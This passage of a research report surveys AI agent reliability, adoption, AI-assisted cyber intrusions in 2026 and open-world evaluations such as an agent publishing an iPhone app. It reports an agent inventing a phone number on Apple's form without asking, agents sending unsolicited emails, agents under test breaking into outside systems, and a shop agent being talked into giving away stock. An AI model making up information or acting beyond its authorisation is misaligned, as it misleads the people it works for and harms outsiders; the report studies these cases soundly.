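Some of that gap may come from the measurement. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because the task set had too few long tasks. At the bottom of that interval, the formula would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the one METR measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 of at least eight hours instead of 14. Errors in the human times can also widen the gap. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that such errors are expected to lower 80% horizons and raise 50% horizons for the most capable models.

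If horizons double every D months, the 80% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon after D × log₂(T₅₀/T₈₀) months. The same calculation works for stricter standards. The table uses doubling times of seven months, close to the long-run rate in METR's original paper, and four months, as a faster alternative.

| Standard and source of the gap | T₅₀ divided by stricter horizon | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if horizons double every 7 months |
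|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, constant failure rate | 3.1 | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| 80%, as measured for Opus 4.5 | 10.7 | 14 months | 2 years |
| 99%, constant failure rate | 69 | 2 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9%, constant failure rate | 693 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |

These waiting times assume that progress continues at a steady pace, that the stricter horizon doubles as fast as the 50% one, and that the work resembles METR's tasks. The first assumption may be too generous for Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from about 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 would have to make almost exactly the second move.

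### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The rows for 99% and 99.9% are the least certain, because they depend on the shape of a curve where there is little data. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), in which s sets the scale and κ determines how the failure rate changes over time. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant rate, and a lower κ means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that a constant rate was probably wrong.

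With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27. The 99% horizon also falls to less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon. But METR's own logistic curve fits the data about equally well, and according to Ord it gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer than the Weibull curve does. Hamilton points out that telling the curves apart where failures are that rare could require more than 10,000 tasks.

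A deeper problem is that such curves can suggest a falling failure rate when the tasks merely differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of eight hours, the agent succeeds on 71% of one-hour tasks on average. A single constant failure rate would then imply 6% success on eight-hour tasks, but the true average is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier kind. The agent appears to become steadier as it works, although its failure rate never changes within any task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves can't rule it out.

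Repeated runs also help test whether an agent's failure rate is constant over the course of a task. If it is, the agent is as likely to succeed on all four runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a four-hour task of the same kind. The longest task it completes four times out of four with 50% probability should then be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon, the longest task it completes in a single run with 50% probability. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Agents therefore repeat short tasks more reliably than a constant failure rate would predict from their performance on long ones. This may be because errors accumulate during a task, or because each minute of a longer task is harder for AI.

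Zhao found no good evidence of a falling rate in any model, and some evidence of a rising rate in five leading models on the older tasks. On the newer tasks, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao counted only tasks on which METR had timed people directly. Planners can use the 80% figures as rough guides, but nobody has a sound basis for predicting when AI will reach 99.9% dependability on long tasks.

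### Measuring dependability directly

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, for qualities that a success rate doesn't measure. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools, and made some tool calls fail. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and had a language model check the customer-service conversations for broken rules. They calculated twelve measures from the results.

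Over 24 months the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models handled broken tools well but did worse when the same request was reworded. The newest models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA they were not much better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund, an error that would keep a company from letting the agent work unsupervised.

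These results seem to conflict with METR's finding that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A model's consistency score can therefore fall as the model becomes more useful. As models improve, they may become dependable on tasks that used to be hard for them while remaining erratic on tasks that are hard for them now. An average over a fixed benchmark can hide this change, whereas the 80% horizon is designed to track it.

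The study shows that the other qualities have not improved as much as accuracy. It covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a product designed for dependability might do better. An agent that cannot tell when it is wrong is hard to use safely, because a person has to check everything it does.

### Thirty years of nearly driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a technology that took decades to go from impressive demonstration to dependable service. In 1995 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a car that steered itself for 98.2% of the way, while a person worked the accelerator and brakes. In the same year Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich sent a car on a trip of more than 1,600 kilometres to Denmark and back. Its computer controlled speed as well as steering, and the car drove itself for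 about 95% of the distance.

The Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for 98.2% of its trip, which left the team to steer for about 51 miles. A taxi without a driver can't rely on its passengers to do that. Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, 25 years after the two trips, though someone watching either trip could reasonably have expected driverless cars within a few years. In late 2026 Waymo sells such rides in a number of American cities, within areas it has chosen and prepared for, but people still do most of the world's driving.

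A driverless car must meet a very high standard. US government figures show a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and a car can't undo a collision or make ten attempts at a junction and keep the best. Rare situations, such as an unusual roadwork layout or a police officer directing traffic, also matter far more at that standard than they did on a motorway in 1995. Driverless cars are a poor guide to software work, where an agent can run the tests and discard a bad attempt, but a better guide to agents that act unsupervised on things that are hard to put right, such as payments, medical records or a company's live database.

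### One success in ten or one failure in a thousand

Whether a given success rate is good enough depends on the value of a success and the damage from a failure. If a success is worth V, an undetected failure causes a loss of L, and each attempt costs c including any checking, an attempt is worthwhile on average when

pV − (1 − p)L − c > 0.

Suppose a company uses an agent to look for security flaws in its own software. A confirmed flaw is worth $5,000, each attempt costs $100, and a failed search does no harm. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the company gains an average of $400 per attempt. Now suppose an agent approves payments. Each approval saves $5, but a mistaken one costs $10,000. Even if only one approval in a thousand is wrong and running the agent costs nothing, the company loses about $5 per payment on average. The agent is worth using only if fewer than one in 2,000 approvals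 are wrong.

One success in ten is useful when people can easily recognise it and failures do little damage. Searching for a mathematical proof or a faster algorithm meets both conditions. So do some forms of misuse, since an attacker who tries to break into many systems may need only one success and can leave others to deal with the failures. In such cases, a capability can matter almost as soon as someone demonstrates it, if people can afford enough attempts.

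Human review can move a task into this group by catching errors before they do damage. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants partly to programmers being able to check the code before using it. They argue that a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant, but not for an agent working alone if its failures are unpredictable. The same model can therefore spread quickly as an assistant years before it should work unattended.

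High dependability also takes far longer to demonstrate. One verified success shows that an agent can do something. An evaluator needs about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in a thousand. The US aviation regulator's target is no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no feasible number of test runs could confirm.

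## Does wide use follow once a capability is available?

People may make little use of a capability even when it is cheap, reliable and available to everyone. Electricity is the standard example. The first American power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At first, factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. Most of the gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

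A best-case test could give decades of warning about AI's wider effects if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, but perhaps only weeks if it spreads as fast as a phone update.

### Decades or the next software update

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the case for best-case evaluation, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate invention (new methods, such as language models) from innovation (products that people can use) and adoption (the decision to use them). Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen, and the largest effects come only after a technology has spread through the productive parts of the economy. A developer may improve a model in months, but a hospital still has to retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how departments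 work together before it can use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades. They describe this as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

That view is compatible with their later warning that new capabilities might soon be common, because many people can use a capability long before it transforms an economy. For example, millions of people might have an agent that can write a working app while software companies are organised much as they were before.

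The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI reaches people through the phones, browsers and office programs they already have, so it doesn't need anything like the wiring of a factory. A company can give a new capability to all its customers in one update. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after the product's launch. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024. Overall adoption was faster than that of the personal computer or the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each kind.

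But the same survey supports the view that adoption is slow. Only 23% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. The first version of the study estimated that the technology assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The share of people who use AI doesn't show how much they use it, because it counts both a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and a programmer who runs agents all day.

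Software that people already have can also spread a poor product quickly. Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in many American hospitals, added a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against their hospital's records in 2021, they found that it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Because hospitals already had Epic's software, they avoided most of the delay in getting the model, but they still had to find out whether it worked for their patients.

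The reply is therefore stronger on access than on productive use. How far productive use lags behind access depends partly on how much an ordinary person can get out of a capable model.

### What people get from a model that can do the task

Bean and colleagues tested this with medical advice in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten that doctors had written. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose a response, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally consult.

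Working alone from the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better on either measure than people who weren't assigned a model.

Much of the loss occurred in the conversation, where some participants left out symptoms the model needed and others received a correct suggestion but did not adopt it. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, and found that the results did not predict how real people would do. An evaluator who gives a model a complete and well-written case removes an obstacle that most patients would face. But the models in the trial are now old, and a newer one could close much of the gap by asking better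 questions, even with no more medical knowledge.

Physical work adds further obstacles. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether language models helped novices with laboratory work that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their safety filters. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

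Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the result is consistent with anything from a three-quarters drop in the success rate to more than a doubling. This is weak evidence that the models had no effect, but it is evidence against their having turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

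There were also signs of a smaller benefit. People with the models generally got further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for some work but often made errors in the most technical parts. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show movements that are hard to describe.

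The trial used mid-2025 models chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Later models may help more, and participants with years of practice using AI may get more from them. The benchmark scores of newer models are a poor substitute for repeating the experiment.

### Use at work and finished output

Surveys of businesses show adoption rising steadily from a low base. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. In late 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Most of that jump reflects the change in the question, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

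The survey also counts a firm as a user whether one employee tried a chatbot or every team relies on agents. OpenAI's own figures suggest that such differences in use can be large. Its December 2025 report on business customers found that workers at the 95th percentile of use sent six times as many messages as the median worker. In January 2026, the company said that its heaviest users relied on its models' more advanced reasoning about seven times as much as typical users did. OpenAI sells these products and has an interest in persuading customers that they could use them more, and a message count doesn't show whether the extra use was worthwhile. Still, the figures are evidence that people with similar access to AI can differ greatly in how they use it.

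Even frequent use may add little to an organisation's final output. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, Cui and colleagues found that access to an AI coding assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%. But developing a product also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test the result with customers and persuade others to use it.

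If coding takes up a fraction f of the time needed to release a product, and AI makes coding s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If coding takes a third of the time needed to release a product and AI makes it three times faster, a team could release about 29% more products in the same period. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could release only 50% more. It could do better by changing the other steps, such as by automating more of its testing, but that kind of reorganisation took factories decades. More code can also slow down the other steps. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests, which suggests that a lot of work may fall to reviewers.

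Older evidence from a whole labour market supports the same conclusion. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations that chatbots could affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, many employers were encouraging the use of chatbots, and users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. The study mostly covers chatbots that answer questions, and agents that complete whole tasks could have larger effects.

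These results suggest that early-warning evaluation gives more lead time for some consequences than for others. The first firms may benefit from a new coding capability within weeks of its release. Competitors and job applicants may feel the effects somewhat later, and national productivity could take many years to change. A government that waits for the productivity figures before acting will have missed most of its chances to prepare for the earlier effects.

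### Why misuse can spread on a different schedule

Many of the things that slow lawful adoption do not apply to attackers. A criminal can use an agent to break into a bank without anyone's approval, while the bank may need approval from its lawyers, security staff and regulators to use the same agent on its live systems. The bank also has to keep its customers' trust.

Attackers can also tolerate many more failures. Rearranging the earlier condition for a worthwhile attempt gives the lowest success rate p at which an agent is worth using, where V is the value of a success, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of an attempt:

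p > (L + c) / (V + L).

For the agent that approves payments, a mistake costs so much that cheaper computing barely changes this threshold. For many attackers, L is close to zero, so the threshold is roughly c/V. If access to a company's network is worth $1,000 to an attacker and each attempt costs $2, the attacker breaks even with one success in 500 attempts. If the cost of an attempt falls tenfold, one success in 5,000 is enough. Lower prices can therefore make this kind of misuse worthwhile even if the agent becomes no more dependable, but most unsupervised lawful uses won't be worthwhile until it does.

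Defenders are closer to the bank's position than to the attacker's, because an automatic defence that blocks the wrong connection or installs a faulty update can shut down the service it was supposed to protect. Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told ITPro, in *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, that the main difficulty was more organisational politics than technology. He called it an "inconvenient truth" that attacks with AI would grow while automated defence might struggle to keep up. The NCSC recommends starting with the lowest-risk actions, which often means having an agent advise a person instead of letting it change a system directly. This reduces L in the formula.

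Not all misuse spreads easily. Participants in the biology trial had no limit on attempts, but each one took physical work and sometimes several days, so nobody could make thousands. They also needed skills they could not simply get from a language model. The argument about attempts that take little effort applies best where an attacker can do everything through a computer, reach many targets and easily tell when an attempt has succeeded. Breaking into poorly protected computer systems meets all of these conditions.

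### The intrusions of autumn 2026

On 1 May 2026, *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI made hackers' work much easier but that the actual scale of autonomous AI attacks was unclear. On 24 November, the agency announced the first confirmed cases in Switzerland. According to its *Hot topics* (2026), attackers had used AI agents against companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and had broken into the victims' systems in every case known to the agency.

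Within two days, by 26 November, the agency knew of five attacks, four of which had succeeded, according to CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says*. Three of the targets operated critical infrastructure. Florian Schütz, the agency's director, told Swiss radio that two of those three attacks had succeeded but that there had been no major outages, as Moneycab reports in *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten*. He did not yet know who was responsible.

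Four successes in five attacks is not a reliable success rate, because failures are probably missing from the count. A company that keeps out an automated attacker may never notice that AI was involved, and it has less reason to tell anyone. Five cases is also a small sample. For comparison, the Swiss NCSC received 200 mandatory reports of attacks on critical infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about 33 a month.

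The attackers seem to have relied on ordinary weaknesses. Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* reports the agency's description of the tools, which search for weak points, choose a method of attack, assess the result and plan the next step. The tools exploit default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, and switch to another known method when a defence stops them. A patient human attacker, or perhaps a simpler program, could have exploited the same weaknesses. The Swiss statements therefore show that attackers used agents and that most of the known attacks worked, but not that the victims would have been safe without AI.

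Britain's NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, affecting organisations in several sectors, according to a statement quoted by Folha de Pernambuco in *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some services had become unavailable, and attackers had broken into some systems. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agency attributed the rise to how quickly and persistently attackers could now work at low cost.

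Attackers could adapt existing tools instead of building their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that ARTEX and similar frameworks began as legitimate software for penetration testing, in which an organisation pays or permits someone to look for ways into its systems. Criminals combined them with open-weight models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The frameworks supplied much of the expert set-up, and the models were cheap enough for many attempts. Earlier demonstrations had benefited from both conditions, which were now largely available to criminals for this kind of attack, and no lawful business had to reorganise first.

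The number of resulting attacks is much less certain. Infrawatch, a security company, found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 computers, but legitimate testers use them too, and a tool can be installed without being used in an attack. The Swiss agency's statement that the number of available tools had nearly doubled since October also describes tools rather than attacks. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the British NCSC's annual total as 1,831 reported attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures can't be used to confirm the rise either, because the year they cover ended on 31 August. Better detection and greater awareness could also account for part of an increase in reports.

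The annual review is more useful as evidence of how attackers had been using AI until then. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, none of the AI use that Britain's NCSC had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. This fits the agency's forecast for the period to 2027 that AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The autumn reports broadly support that forecast, although many of the British cases involved weak passwords and badly configured systems rather than missing updates.

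Tests of the best models show much more ability than these attacks required. In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported on an AISI simulation of a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

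Organisations with weak passwords faced automated attacks before most criminals had access to anything like the systems in that test. The capability of the best available model was a poor guide to when those attacks would arrive, and the prices of adequate open-weight models and the spread of ready-made attack tools were better ones. For an organisation with strong defences, AISI's result is the more relevant warning, and the time it has left depends largely on how soon attackers can get a model that capable without its safeguards.

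Some of the British agency's advice would make it more expensive for attackers to succeed through repeated attempts. It recommends limiting how many requests an account can make, and setting up decoys that no legitimate user would touch, which reveal an agent's presence and use up its time and budget. The agency expects that AI will eventually be the best defence against these attacks, but that such defences will take time to mature. In the meantime, it recommends familiar measures such as taking unnecessary services off the internet and fixing known weaknesses, which organisations can start before knowing what the next model can do.

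## How do open-world evaluations find the most an AI agent can do?

Fixing known weaknesses makes sense whatever the next model can do. More expensive preparations, such as changing how an institution handles the applications it receives, are easier to justify with evidence that a particular capability is coming. Open-world evaluations are designed to provide that evidence. Evaluators give an agent one long, realistic task, help it past incidental obstacles, and then study what it did.

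Kapoor and colleagues, who coined the term "open-world evaluation", see the method as the latest in a series of increasingly laborious tests. The simplest tests consist of single questions, and slightly richer ones use open-ended chat. Agent benchmarks use whole tasks, and some also include a review of the agent's log, the record of its actions and reasoning. Open-world evaluations depend mainly on the log.

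### Five dimensions of a test

Kapoor and colleagues classify tests along five dimensions, none of which is decisive alone.

Openness means the agent works among real users, services or platforms instead of in a sealed environment, or sandbox. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. An early version lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later one made a profit, but staff of the *Wall Street Journal* still talked it into giving away its stock, which simulated customers might never have tried to do.

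A task's length is the time it would take a person, usually days or weeks. Over a long run, an agent can lose track of its instructions or get stuck. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the video game *Pokémon Red* in 2025, it spent about 80 hours in one area, while most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. This test was long but not open, because the game ran in a sandbox.

Open-world evaluations use few tasks, often just one, so evaluators can spend freely on each and examine the results closely. Having so few tasks also lets people intervene during the run, whereas in a benchmark they usually only set up the environment.

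The last dimension is how the work is judged. People who know the subject read the log and inspect the result, often using software to search logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. The same tasks can count as open-world or not, depending on who grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for experts to grade. But most published scores come from a version that a language model grades, which is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

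A success in an open-world evaluation establishes a lower bound on what agents can do, though Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim as finding an upper bound. A better scaffold or a larger budget might have achieved more. A failure shows only that one agent failed with the help it had.

### An agent publishes an app

CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, is a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. For its first experiment, published in April 2026, the group asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so Kapoor and colleagues were more interested in the publishing process, in which a developer has to set up security certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, publish a privacy policy, answer compliance questions and satisfy Apple's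 reviewers.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can control a web browser and keep working for days. The team gave it almost complete control of a virtual Mac and accounts for email, the code-hosting site GitHub and Apple's developer programme. They left most of OpenClaw's settings unchanged so the result would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. They also told the agent that this was a test, since models increasingly recognise tests anyway. The agent would lose credit for avoidable requests for help, but not for handing over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

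Two dry runs exposed faults in the set-up. Both stopped before the agent contacted the App Store, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The set-up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model use.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. It then checked for a decision every five minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

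People stepped in five times. They logged in to the developer account, answered a security prompt that Apple deliberately keeps software from answering, restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and approved the app's release. Kapoor and colleagues attribute these four interventions to Apple's requirements or to their own set-up. The other was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it already had. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored key that let it check the app's status without logging in.

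Human help of this kind can make it unclear how much the agent did itself. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call. But they describe each intervention, so a reader who disagrees can recount the faults, and even with five, the agent would still have done nearly all of the work. A more important gap is that the run didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

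The log also contained an error that nobody had noticed during the run. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent made one up from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the team. Apple still approved the app, even though its sound switch did nothing and a store screenshot had obvious formatting errors, so App Store approval is weak evidence of quality.

The invented number did little harm, but a test on a live system can affect outsiders. The team checked on the agent once a day, and the agent needed only 45 minutes to build and submit the app, so Apple could have received the false information before anyone looked. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Far more serious incidents followed in 2026, when agents under test at AI companies broke into the systems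 of outside organisations.

### From one app to a thousand

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost about $8,400. A script that checked once an hour would presumably have cost almost nothing.

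A spammer would need to do the set-up only once. Eight hours of work and $50, spread over 1,000 apps, come to 29 seconds and five cents per app. This is why Kapoor and colleagues warned that app stores might soon receive thousands of submissions from agents, although a person would still have to complete the steps Apple reserves for humans.

A single successful run can support such a warning because it shows that the threat is plausible, though not how large it will be. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. Even that rate could be enough for a spammer. At $25 per attempt, each published app would cost an average of $500, plus whatever the spammer spent on monitoring. A company that wanted to rely on the agent would need many more runs, since even five successes in five attempts would show only that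 the success rate is at least about 55%, at the same confidence level.

### What did Apple gain from the warning?

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the experiment four weeks before they published it. They report no reply. By then, the number of new apps in the App Store was already rising. TechSpot (2026) cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that new apps per year peaked at 890,000 in 2016, fell to about 420,000 in 2022 and recovered to about 600,000 in 2025. Developers added almost 560,000 more in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the 2025 rate.

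Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood* (2026) cites an April report by The Information, a technology news site, of an 84% year-on-year jump. That figure covered a single quarter, so the surge was well under way before the CRUX result became public. Kapoor and colleagues also noted signs that coding agents had begun to slow Apple's reviews.

Much of this surge came from people using AI coding tools rather than from agents working alone. Digital Trends, citing the *New York Times*, describes a Chicago engineer who had never made an app before. His first app took seven weeks and got 1,300 downloads, while his second took about a week and got 20,000. Most newcomers probably did worse, because total App Store downloads rose by only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first part of 2026.

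Developers and Apple disagree about how much the surge in submissions has slowed reviews. Developers complained of waiting weeks, while Apple told the *New York Times* that it cleared 90% of submissions within 48 hours. In October 2026, several game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that Apple's approvals could take weeks, while Google's were as fast as before. Apple replied that it had processed an average of 378,000 submissions a week over the previous 12 weeks and took 1.5 days on average to review them. It said some new apps take longer because they need more scrutiny.

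Both accounts could be true. Apple's total appears to include updates to existing apps, which the company said it had prioritised. If new apps kept appearing at the early 2026 rate of about 21,500 a week, they would make up about 6% of those submissions. Counting rejected and repeated submissions would raise that share, but the average wait across all submissions could still be short while some new apps waited for weeks. The CRUX app had waited ten days.

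Apple also changed its rules twice. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reproduces the June version of the rule against spam. Under the old wording, Apple already barred unoriginal apps in crowded categories and threatened to expel spammers from its developer programme. Apple may now also remove existing apps of common types, such as flashlights and simple timers, if developers do not update them or if the apps attract no customers. This applies regardless of how people make the apps.

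Cybernews' *Apple tightens App Store rules to keep AI nudification apps out* reports that the October changes explicitly ban apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent. According to *Apple cambia le regole dell'App Store* (2026), Apple also strengthened its rule against hidden features, so developers who try to conceal them can lose their accounts. The changes followed a year of reports about "nudify" apps and an order from the San Francisco authorities to remove eight of them. The changes do not limit how many apps anyone can submit.

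Apple's changes to its review process come closer to what Kapoor and colleagues recommended. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had automated more of its reviews, improved its abuse detection and added safeguards against developers who repeatedly submit an app without fixing known problems. It attributed these steps to the volume of submissions, and there is no public evidence that the CRUX warning prompted any of them.

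The warning therefore came too late to alert Apple to a surge, which Apple could see in its own figures. But the experiment added evidence that an agent could also handle the forms, the privacy policy and the submission. This matters because more reviewers would help with a surge from many first-time developers, while limits on each account would do more against a surge from a few spammers.

It is unclear whether the predicted spam has arrived. The public figures count apps but don't show how many came from agents working alone, and Kapoor and colleagues gave neither a date nor a number precise enough to check. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store from 2009 to 2016, told the *New York Times* that low-effort apps are not necessarily a problem, since an online store doesn't run out of shelf space. He worried more that harmful apps would get past busy reviewers. Reviewers did approve an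 app with an invented phone number, which gives some support to his concern.

### A compiler, a browser and Bun

The breathing app required little programming. Carlini's compiler, a web browser from the coding-tool company Cursor, and the rewrite of Bun show more clearly how much software AI agents can produce.

| Project | Output and time | Estimated cost of model use | Human help | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
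| C compiler | About 100,000 lines in two weeks | $20,000 | Monitoring | Compiled Linux, but the resulting programs ran slowly |
| Cursor's browser | Over a million lines in one week | $10,000 to $50,000 | Set-up only | Displayed simple websites, but was far from ready for users |
| Bun | 535,496 lines translated in 11 days | $165,000 | A translation guide and frequent repairs to the workflows | Checked against an existing suite with a million assertions |

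The compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests and could compile large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. But the code it produced was less efficient than that of GCC, a standard compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the compiler's own code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one fault tended to break something else. One user complained that it failed on "hello world", often the first program a beginner writes.

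According to Kapoor and colleagues, enthusiasts saw the project as months of expert work done in days, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would have produced. Both had a point, because the project is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task but much weaker evidence that they can deliver software fit for everyday use.

Cursor's Wilson Lin ran hundreds of agents based on GPT-5.2 to write a web browser. When they worked as equals, only two or three made effective progress, so he reorganised them into a hierarchy. Anyone who tested only the first arrangement would have badly underestimated what the model could do. The finished browser still had serious faults, and one user who tried to build it from the published code got 32 errors.

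The cost per line of code was about 1 to 5 cents for the browser, 20 cents for the compiler and 31 cents for Bun. Lines are a crude measure, and translating a working program is different from writing a new one. Still, the browser had the least human help and was both the cheapest per line and the furthest from usable. Kapoor and colleagues found no clear relationship between cost and difficulty across ten open-world evaluations.

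Bun's creator supervised the agents so closely that the rewrite is especially hard to credit to the agents alone. It provides little evidence of what they could have done for someone who didn't know the code. But for a company that employs such experts, the combined performance of expert and agents may be more useful to know.

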